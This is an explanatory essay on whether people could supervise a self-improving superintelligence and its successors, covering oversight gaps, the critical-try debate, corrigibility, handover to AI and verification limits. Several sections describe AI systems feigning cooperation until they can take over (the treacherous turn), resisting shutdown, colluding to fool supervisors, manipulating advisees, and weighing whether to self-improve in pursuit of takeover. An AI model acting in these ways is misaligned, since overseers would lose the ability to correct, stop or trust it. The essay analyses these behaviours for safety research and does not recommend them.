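# Human supervision of a self-improving superintelligence during and after its first deployment

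## What it would mean to supervise an AI that builds its successors

Human supervision of AI means watching an AI system, understanding and judging its work, and directing, correcting or stopping it. A person can, at least in principle, check the results of most systems in use today. A radiologist, for example, can look at the scan again. Supervision would be harder with a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, including AI research. If such a system designed its own replacement, and the replacement designed another, people would have to supervise a series of systems, each more capable than the one they had just learned to manage. It is unclear whether they could understand what each system does, judge it in time, and still stop or correct it.

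### Machines that design machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a machine better than people at design can produce something better than anything people could produce. If people built that machine, it can therefore produce something better than itself, and so can its product. This holds only if nothing gets in the way, and Chalmers includes disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the possible obstacles. Effective human supervision could provide that prevention.

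Good also set a condition, which Chalmers leaves out of the quotation. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage). Good was counting on the machine to provide the method for controlling it. Much current work on scalable oversight (methods meant to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems, usually with AI help) relies on a similar assumption.

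*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term recursive self-improvement for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then build their own. A successor is the next model in that chain, built wholly or largely by the current one. Some people now pursue this openly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) mentions a startup named Recursive that advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards it.

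People also use "self-improvement" more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds the term applied to models that revise a draft answer, models that train on text they generated, programs that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising a draft answer changes nothing that the next version of the model inherits, and it poses no new problem for a supervisor.

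In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary machine learning. They write a learning system as *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*), where *E* is the system's experience and *h* is the policy, or way of behaving, that the system learns from it. *B* is the inductive bias, the preferences that settle which policy the system adopts when several fit the experience equally well. In ordinary machine learning, people typically fix *B* in advance. In recursive self-improvement, the system improves *B* by itself and also revises *U*, the function that updates *B*. Pu and colleagues allow that human approval may remain part of this process.

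*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. On this definition, hiring a bigger review board would not close the capability gap, meaning how much more able the supervised system is than its overseer. The "system" might also consist of millions of copies working in parallel. But Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can halt, copy and restore a digital system at will, which no manager can do with an employee. This gives supervisors real advantages for as long as they keep that control.

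### One turn of the development cycle

A company developing a new model first has to choose a goal, such as making it better at long programming tasks, and decide which ideas for reaching that goal deserve computing time. A human supervisor can set the goal, rule out lines of research and reserve resources for safety work. Anthropic reported in June that Claude still fell well short of people in this kind of judgement, though it could often find the method once a person had supplied the goal. That human advantage may not last. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. And when an AI draws up the shortlist of ideas, the supervisor makes only part of the choice.

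The next step is to design experiments, which means choosing what to change, what data to use, and what result will count as success. A supervisor can help most by fixing the measure of success beforehand and preventing the system from changing it. Even with a fixed measure, there is a risk of reward hacking, where the system scores well without doing what the measure's designers intended. Pu and colleagues add that when the improvement procedure can also revise the evaluation criteria, a score may rise only because it now measures something different.

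People, and increasingly AI agents, then write the code. Human supervisors can review each change before it enters the shared codebase, restrict which files and machines an agent may touch, and require tests. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, doubt that live human review of AI-written changes means much in a complex system, because even its maintainers very often do not understand what a change will affect. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. This helps with the volume, but one Claude model is then checking another's work and could miss errors caused by a blind spot they share.

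During training, the next stage, a supervisor can watch the run for signs of failure, pause it, alter the data or go back to an earlier saved copy. Chan and colleagues write that people monitor large runs using rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that data on how well AI can help with this are still limited. A person can learn little from reading the numbers that make up a trained model, so supervisors have to do most of their judging when the model is tested.

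Testers examine what the model can do and how well what it pursues matches what its developers or users intend (its alignment). They also try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. The supervisor sets the pass mark and can send the model back. Testing is less reliable when the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Manheim and Homewood also describe a treadmill problem, in which the methods for diagnosing models fall behind as the models improve.

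First deployment is the first time a system does real work, whether inside its developer or in the world, and internal use can begin well before the public release. Anthropic's charts, for example, have one entry for a model called Mythos Preview under "internal access" and a later one for its release. Once an AI that does AI research has access to the codebase and the computing cluster, it can start work on its successor before any customer has used it. A supervisor who leaves the hard questions until the release date lets the next cycle begin before they are answered. The important decisions are what the model may read, change and run, and who has to approve it.

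While the model works, people can read its logs, set alarms for unusual behaviour, narrow its permissions or shut it down. Chan and colleagues think AI work could be easier to audit than equivalent human work, because it leaves extensive logs and a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. A company can also monitor AI agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. But supervision can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel, which fails when the only passengers are children.

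The next cycle then starts with the new model in a larger role, which makes supervising it different from supervising any other powerful tool. For a single update, Pu and colleagues want reviewers to be able to see what changed and why it was accepted. Over a line of successors, reviewers must also be able to trace how the changes add up and undo them. When the system revises the improvement procedure, earlier checks may no longer hold, and the revision may also affect the tools for auditing and rollback. One such revision could leave a company unable to reverse any update, even if it had reviewed every one carefully.

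### Supervision, oversight and control

Writers on AI use "oversight" and "control" loosely, and when they define the words they disagree. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both and separate the two mainly by timing and level. They define control as operational measures applied before or during a system's operation, such as programmed limits, sandboxes and required human approval for each action. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, through audits, incident reports and liability. They class red-teaming as oversight even though it comes before deployment. They also insist that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control to act on the findings.

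Other definitions of oversight include the power to intervene. Chan and colleagues say an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the development process and exercises informed control over it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. It divides oversight into a real-time layer for correcting single outputs, a systemic layer for monitoring trends and retraining the system, and a compliance layer for enforcing rules.

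The older management writing that Manheim and Homewood review separates control from oversight in a way that suits a superintelligence better. It defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching others' activities without doing things directly. In what follows, oversight means watching, understanding and judging what a system does, and control means the power to direct, block, correct or stop it. Supervision means both together. This split distinguishes two failures. People might see that a successor is dangerous but be unable to stop it, or they might have a working stop button and not know that they should press it.

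### What an effective supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. They set out four conditions that a person must meet to do that reliably.

The first condition Sterz and colleagues set is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A button that does nothing fails this condition, and so does a workplace that routinely ignores the person's objections. They call these "pseudo-options". With a self-improving system, causal power would have to extend to copies and successors. It would also depend on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people attempting it.

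Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient if it lets the supervisor achieve the relevant objectives, so it need not be perfect. A person who cannot follow a successor's design might therefore still know enough to refuse it, for example because it failed a test whose result is easy to interpret. But that person could hardly tell a brilliant design from a subtly harmful one if both passed. Refusing every design would be safe in a narrow sense, but it would defeat the company's purpose in building a superintelligence.

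The other two conditions concern the supervisor's state. Self-control means the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who lacks it because they are tired or drunk. Sterz and colleagues mention jobs so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A system skilled at persuasion would also threaten self-control. Fitting intentions means the person wants to reduce the risk, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not.

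Sterz and colleagues propose these conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient when one person supervises. Large organisations divide them among different people. The engineer who notices a fault in a training run may have no authority to halt it, and the executive who has the authority may hear about it a week later. In such a company, supervision fails even though each condition is met by someone.

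### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define terms for assessing whether there is enough supervision. Oversight demand is how much oversight a development process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff and tools. Oversight achieved is the oversight that actually takes place. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Because they count informed control as part of oversight, this gap measures the shortfall in supervision as a whole.

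A hypothetical example shows why capacity and achievement need separate names. Suppose a laboratory ought to review 100 AI-written changes a week. Its staff could review 60 properly but, with a deadline near, they review only 40. The gap is 60 reviews, and hiring more staff would not fix the 20 that existing staff had the capacity to do. Now suppose AI agents raise the output to 500 changes a week, while AI review tools raise the number of proper reviews to 300. The laboratory now reviews more than seven times as many changes as before, but the gap has grown from 60 to 200.

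Chan and colleagues list ways automation could narrow or widen the gap. It could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to spend time on review, producing better monitoring tools, and replacing error-prone people with more reliable systems. It could widen the gap by yielding results in mathematics that no reviewer knows, tempting companies to employ fewer researchers, and reducing the hands-on familiarity with the code that lets a person notice something odd. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, because approving the next model might mean approving a much larger jump in ability. Researchers could also spend the freed time making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again.

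As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the lists do not settle which way the balance tips. They propose that companies measure it, for instance by recording how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many errors are later found to have passed review. They track changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, face the same difficulty with a related quantity, the capability of AI minus society's capacity to control it. They observe that neither term has an agreed scale and that an unchanging gap may already be unsafe. The example of the 100 changes also treats all reviews as alike, but a laboratory supervising a superintelligence could have enough reviewers and hours and still approve changes that none of the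 reviewers understands.

### Evidence about a system that does not yet exist

In December 2026, AI systems carry out a large share of AI research. No company reports a fully autonomous development cycle. In June, Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

Nobody has supervised a self-improving superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Pu and colleagues separate findings on systems that revise their own improvement procedure from findings on related systems and from arguments about the future. Even in the most direct studies, researchers testing a revised procedure focus more on whether it makes the system more capable than on whether the system also kept to its constraints and whether people could still intervene.

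There are several kinds of indirect evidence, each with a different weakness. A philosophical argument can address a superintelligence directly, but it depends on premises that nobody can yet check. Theorems hold at any level of ability, provided the real system satisfies their assumptions. Mathematical models of the pace of progress estimate how much time supervisors might have, using guesses about quantities that are hard to measure. Experiments on present models provide actual observations, but someone must then argue that the results would hold across a far larger capability gap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure seen in today's systems establishes that such failures occur, without giving the probability of a catastrophe.

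Studies of pilots, plant operators and others who monitor automated systems should remain applicable even as AI changes a great deal, because human attention spans will stay much the same. Research on AI models lacks this advantage, although the studies of human operators look the most remote from the subject. Figures and incidents reported by AI companies come from the places where a first deployment would probably happen, but the companies largely choose what to publish. Laws and company commitments can establish who has the authority to halt a system, but not whether the halt would work, which is a technical question.

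## Arguments about whether people could oversee something smarter than themselves

### Predicting moves and judging results

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, reprints Vinge's account to introduce a difficulty in reasoning about any smarter mind.

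Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that people cannot predict exactly what a more capable system will do in a domain too complicated for perfect play, such as chess. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. A person who could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves, at least without a machine's help. The argument also applies when one system builds another, so whoever approves a more capable successor, whether a person or the current model, has to do so without knowing exactly what it will do.

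People can still know a good deal about such a system. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a player who cannot foresee the moves of the chess program Stockfish can easily foresee that it will win. But this prediction depends on knowing that Stockfish's goal is to win. If supervisors were unsure whether a superintelligence was aligned, they could be confident that it would achieve its goals and still not know what those goals were.

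A thought experiment on Arbital bears on alarms for unusual behaviour. A human opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The opponent gives each move the same probability for both programs but expects the games to go very differently. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while the same move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the opponent missed. A supervisor therefore cannot treat a superintelligence's surprising action as a sign of error.

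One reply is that a supervisor has to judge results, which doesn't require predicting moves. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a point-by-point answer to Yudkowsky, that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Supervisors can also use a machine's help and run a copy of the system in a sandbox, though this shows its behaviour only in the situations they thought to set up.

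Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the research institute MIRI. He argued that the effects of a very capable AI's outputs depend on a world that people only partly understand, so people cannot tell whether the effects will be good by inspecting the outputs. He compares this with showing the plans of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. He adds that a capable system could choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

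Christiano's claim is convincing where the result comes soon and is easy to interpret, as with a proof that a simple program can check or code whose speed can be measured. The design of a successor is much harder to judge, because what matters is how the successor will behave later, with abilities and opportunities it does not have during the inspection. Judging by results also assumes that people will still be able to act after they see the results.

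### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that this assumption fails at the point where it matters most. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While an AI system is too weak to overpower people, they can survive its failures and learn from them.
2. Once a system is strong enough, a serious failure of alignment kills everyone, and nobody gets to try again.
3. People can therefore test their safety methods only on systems that are still too weak to be dangerous in this way.
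4. A stronger system has new options and new ways of thinking, which may defeat methods that worked before.
5. So the methods have to work the first time, on a kind of system that nobody has tried them on.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes one way a stronger system could differ from a weaker one, which he calls a treacherous turn. An AI with goals of its own cooperates while it is weak, because misbehaving would lead people to correct it, and stops cooperating once they no longer can. Until then, a safe system and a patient unsafe one would look alike in every test. Yudkowsky expects such deception to be one problem among many. If it is typical in how early it appears, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear even later, though that figure is a guess about an average, with no data behind it. He also says that alignment is not impossible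 in principle, and that people could probably solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town is a poor test of how he would rule a country, because the townspeople can still beat him up. Developers could try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to seize power, but that would test only systems foolish enough to fall for it. Self-improvement makes the problem worse, because what developers learn from studying one model applies to its successors only if they have a correct theory of how the internals change from one model to the next. They cannot test that theory in advance either.

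Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try and that it has to succeed. The disagreement is about how much people can learn before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in systems too weak to do great harm. Christiano also doubts that developers will ever need to make one large leap from weak systems to strong ones, since they can keep training for alignment as ability gradually rises. An AI also could not easily hide its abilities until the end, because training keeps selecting for systems that do impressive things.

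Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a related objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. In the comments on the post, an alignment researcher retells the Bob story without the threshold. In this version, many generations of Bobs would work first as interns, then as managers, then as real mayors and governors. To give no warning, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it more likely that people would have "many shots" and miss them all.

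Participants replying in the same discussion accept that the change is gradual but deny that this closes the gap. They argue that, however small the steps, a system at some point becomes able to take over, and people can only then find out whether their monitoring catches an attempt that could succeed. If it fails, nobody can improve it and test it again. Another participant answers that a new environment is not always dangerous, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair objection to the abstract form of the argument, which shows that a step is untested but not that it is likely to fail.

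Whether early failures would help depends on which faults they reveal. If a fault grows steadily and visibly as the system becomes more capable, supervisors can extrapolate from a long record of evidence, but if part of the fault is that the system waits for a real opportunity to misbehave, that record lacks the evidence they need most. People also have to act on what they see, and Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

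Small steps in ability are of limited use to a supervisor if AI does the research and several steps happen before anyone has understood the first. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual until AI can do research autonomously and then jump, because it would be hard to stop at a system that can do research but is not yet much more competent than people. Christiano also allows that the world could go from seeing large effects from AI to being unrecognisable within months.

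### Every builder has to solve the problem again

Once an AI builds its own successor, it becomes a supervisor itself. Turchin (2018) calls this the "parent and child" problem in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. A program that rewrites the lines it is currently executing may crash, so an AI would do better to change a copy and start it on another computer. That leaves two AIs of similar power, a parent and a child. With today's models, the old and new versions are separate anyway, because developers normally train a new model alongside the old one.

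Turchin argues that the parent AI now faces the same problem its developers faced. It wants the child AI to be more capable but still pursue the parent's goals. It has to check the child for bugs, test its values, and be able to shut it down before it can resist. A larger improvement is easier to demonstrate but makes the child harder to control. If all goes well, the parent must let itself be switched off, which it might refuse to do.

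A sufficiently capable AI might solve the problem of controlling its successors. Turchin suggests that even an AI that had escaped human control because of a flawed safety theory could repair the theory and apply it to its own successors. But this would not help people, because the successors would be under the control of an AI that no longer answered to people.

An AI might instead decide not to build a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear a successor it could not align as people have to fear the AI itself. On the Lawfare podcast, he says the danger is lower if AI systems can understand this risk before they can improve themselves. The AI's reluctance would help only if the developer respected it, since the developer could still order the work or give it to a less cautious system.

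Turchin gives a condition for when an AI intent on taking over would refrain from self-improvement:

*p*₁ > *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *p*₁ is the AI's chance of taking over as it is, *p*₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and *p*₃ is the chance that self-improvement does not destroy it. Suppose *p*₁ is 0.3, *p*₂ is 0.9 and *p*₃ is 0.3. The product of *p*₂ and *p*₃ is 0.27, which is less than *p*₁, so the AI does better by staying as it is. An AI that stopped improving itself for this reason would still be trying to take over. Salib also warns that AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic without any self-improvement.

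Finally, the parent might build a faulty child without noticing. Testing takes a lot of work even when success is easy to define. Turchin reports that a programmer has to run more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new chess program is 1 per cent better than the old one. Values can't be scored like chess games, and Turchin expects the amount of testing needed to grow exponentially with a system's complexity. Small risks also add up over a chain of successors. If each builder had a 95 per cent chance of passing on its alignment intact, and each success were independent of the others, the chance of an intact chain would be about 60 per cent after ten successors and 36 per cent after twenty. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and independence is a large assumption, since a good builder might also repair faults it had inherited.

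In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) notes that most of a self-improving system's code may change from one generation to the next, and asks what "self" then refers to. Yampolskiy argues that the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A supervisor's approval of one model should therefore not carry over to the next merely because the two share a name.

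Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that there is a single self doing the improving. Salvaggio takes up the idea that every improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement, such as an automatic check on whether code works. These signals work well for coding and mathematics but poorly for deciding which questions to ask. In a study from summer 2026, AI agents trying to answer research questions from unpublished papers kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed, though later models may not share this limit. The idea about signals is more useful here than the paper's forecast because it gives people something definite to supervise. For each signal, they can ask what judgement it replaced and how well it does the job.

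### Whether supervisors can improve as well

The arguments so far assume a fixed human supervisor and a system that keeps improving, but Christiano has long argued that the system itself could help keep its successors correctable. An agent normally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so a distorted version of what people want would persist or get worse from one successor to the next. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his claim that a corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself. If it has misunderstood its overseer, it still has a reason to help correct the mistake. Successors would therefore drift towards corrigibility, as a ball near the bottom of a bowl rolls to the lowest point. Christiano calls the region where this happens a "basin of attraction".

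If that is right, the chain calculation above is too pessimistic, because later links would repair earlier ones. But Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what went wrong and fix it. On this view, the pull towards corrigibility comes at least partly from the engineers. It would weaken when supervisors most needed it, as successors developed faults that the engineers could neither find nor understand.

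Yudkowsky doubts that a very capable system would be corrigible. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Training it to accept shutdown would be like teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555, and the exception would probably break on unfamiliar problems. MIRI tried and failed to find a formal design that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Christiano replies that one small institute's failure is weak evidence about a problem that people have put little effort into. He adds that if people had bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, as they breed animals, those traits would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour. They might break down only far beyond that range, but a superintelligence is by definition far beyond it.

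*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions whether there needs to be a single powerful agent to correct. Drexler pictures AI research as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as proposing an algorithm, testing a component or criticising a design. The technology as a whole improves recursively, but no single service has the job of improving itself or pursuing a goal in the wider world. People stay outside the research loop, choosing what to develop and watching for trouble, so basic research does not have to wait for them.

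An AI that only gives advice can still get its way by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler proposes rewarding an adviser for how good the outcome would be if people followed its advice, whether or not they do. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of being accepted, plan B is worth 7 and has a 90 per cent chance, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. An adviser that maximises expected results favours B, at 6.3 against 5, and gains from any trick that makes acceptance more likely. Under Drexler's proposal, the adviser recommends A and gains nothing by persuasion. Someone still has to score the outcomes correctly, and Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is merely appealing.

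Dividing work among separate AI services, as Drexler proposes, gives supervisors smaller things to check, and the services can check one another. But developers would have to keep choosing this approach. Companies now use AI agents for long tasks with many steps, and Drexler acknowledges that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. If people only monitor the research loop from outside and never delay it, several more cycles may finish before they find a problem. To stop a bad successor, they need at least some points where the loop pauses for human review.

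In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose "co-improvement", in which both AI and human researchers improve by working together. Developers would train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and measure how well it does so. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement, because people and AI are good at different things, and safer, because people can steer at each step.

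The speed advantage of co-improvement may end before the safety advantage does. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, with a superintelligence that can improve itself as the likely end result. Once human researchers mostly slow the work down, speed becomes a reason to leave them out, and a company would have to keep them for safety alone. Before then, co-improvement could still help people keep their hands-on familiarity with the work.

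### Handing supervision over to AI

Some researchers conclude that human supervision needs to last only for a while. Versions of this handover argument appear in the discussion under Shlegeris's *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it also lies behind company plans to automate alignment research. It can take this form:

1. People can supervise AI systems up to about the level of the best human experts.
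2. At that level, people can find out whether a system is trustworthy.
3. A trustworthy system at that level can align a slightly more capable successor at least as well as people could, and the successor can do the same for the next.
4. So human supervision has to hold only until people hand the task to trustworthy AI.

One participant in the discussion recommends handing over to AI at roughly the lowest level at which it is clearly better than people, including at difficult conceptual work. This keeps the capability gap as small as possible while still making the change worthwhile. The AIs could do a great deal of alignment research between increases in ability, and could also use their position to slow things down. Christiano supports part of this, arguing that AI able to double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

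The objection is that the second premise assumes what supervision was supposed to establish. A system that wanted to take over would try hard to look trustworthy at this moment, and Yudkowsky argues that people cannot settle a question by observing an AI's behaviour if the AI may want to deceive them about the answer. Having a second AI check the first helps only if the two do not cooperate against their supervisors. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to find ways to cooperate, whereas Drexler considers such collusion fragile and easy to disrupt.

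Another participant in the discussion criticised the timetable, comparing the plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Even a defender of handover in the same discussion guessed that the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI might be about 50 per cent if companies let development run at its default speed and spent 5 per cent of their effort on well-chosen alignment work. Barak complains in *A non-review* that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI as either too weak to help with alignment or too dangerous to use. There could well be a useful range of capability in between. The plan depends on how wide that range is and on whether developers could stay in it long enough to check the systems they meant to trust.

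People could also hand over the daily work and keep the power to take it back, but they would still need a way to tell when they should. If they gave up that power, the handover would itself be a critical try, though with a system much closer to their own level than a superintelligence would be.

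## Mathematical results on verifying, trusting and switching off a stronger system

If supervisors had a proof that a successor was safe, they would not need to predict its moves or infer its goals from its behaviour, and a valid proof stays valid however large the capability gap becomes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have therefore asked how much one program can establish about another. They have also asked whether a machine can trust a successor it designed, and what could give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch.

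### Why no program can check every program

Some programs finish and others run for ever. It would be useful to have a checker that could read any program, together with its input, and report which of these will happen. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such checker can exist, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the checker exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
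2. Use it to write a new program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program would finish when run on its own text.
3. If the checker answers yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the checker answers no, Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. Whatever the checker predicts, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong after all.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the same limit to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can reliably tell whether any given program will eventually print "yes". Any program can be placed inside a longer one that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The longer program prints "yes" only if the original finishes, so a reliable checker for printing "yes" would also solve the halting problem. Questions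 about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, remain easy to answer.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this construction to harm. They assume the best case, in which people can state precisely what counts as harm. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. The combined program does harm only if the arbitrary program finishes. A checker that could recognise harm in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

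That conclusion depends on the definition of containment, which requires a strategy that stops the system whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. A checker that blocks everything meets the first requirement, and so does one that allows only programs it can prove harmless. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. Supervisors don't need such a checker if they are willing to reject some harmless systems.

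The theorem also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies to any machine that can run any program, including an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, especially one that learns. This worry is sensible, but it comes from what a superintelligence could do rather than from the theorem.

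Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions can be with "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all programs of a given size. The champion with five internal states, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, experts believed that about 40 other five-state machines would never stop but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, despite having no general method for deciding whether a program stops.

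### Building only what people can check

A developer could build only systems simple enough to verify, as engineers do with train-scheduling software, instead of trying to approve arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this option for a superintelligence, which in their view needs a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. They think machines couldn't help with problems such as epidemics and poverty without these.

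That is a judgement about what a useful system needs, and no theorem supports it. Programmers can write programs that nobody can analyse in a general-purpose language, but they don't have to. For example, engineers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, in the general-purpose language C and have proved that it meets its specification.

Another response to Turing's result is that it concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, discusses one such proposal, by Melo and colleagues, to restrict AI to systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one could in principle check a single finite system by searching through everything it can do. But the search can be too long to finish in practice. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and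 a single kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different patterns.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that certifying a property across all possible finite configurations is again undecidable. A developer about to run one particular system doesn't need a guarantee that broad. Such a guarantee would matter more for a system that keeps changing its configuration, though people could still check each new configuration before it runs, if they had the resources.

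For present AI models, the harder problem is defining what to prove. An operating system's specification can list what each command must do, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover manipulating a voter or designing a subtly faulty successor. A valid proof based on a poor definition would give false comfort. Proofs are also difficult because models consist largely of numbers produced by training, and nobody arranged those numbers to make proofs easy.

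Developers could still try to prove narrower claims, for example that a system's software has no way to send data outside a certain network. Such a proof would cover only the routes included in its description of the hardware and software. Within those limits, it would give people more control over a system whose reasoning they did not understand.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even a perfect proof about the current model does not establish what its successor will do. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns the next version. Suppose the rule depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Given a further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second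 time, because keeping the same safety status through an update is also a property that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next update. That conclusion would limit lasting certification to systems that have stopped changing in any way that matters. But the theorem covers unsafe programs as well as safe ones, and a question that is undecidable across all programs can still be easy to answer for the safe ones.

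An example in the paper shows the gap. A program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update rule deletes every answer except the one for input zero. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, but it makes every safe program unsafe. A checker that always predicts failure would therefore be right about every safe program.

The stronger conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose the update treats the program's answer to input zero as the code of a second program, and makes the new version finish running that second program before answering anything. Whether a safe program stays safe then depends on whether the second program halts, which no checker can decide in every case. A company therefore faces this impossibility only if its update process allows changes like this.

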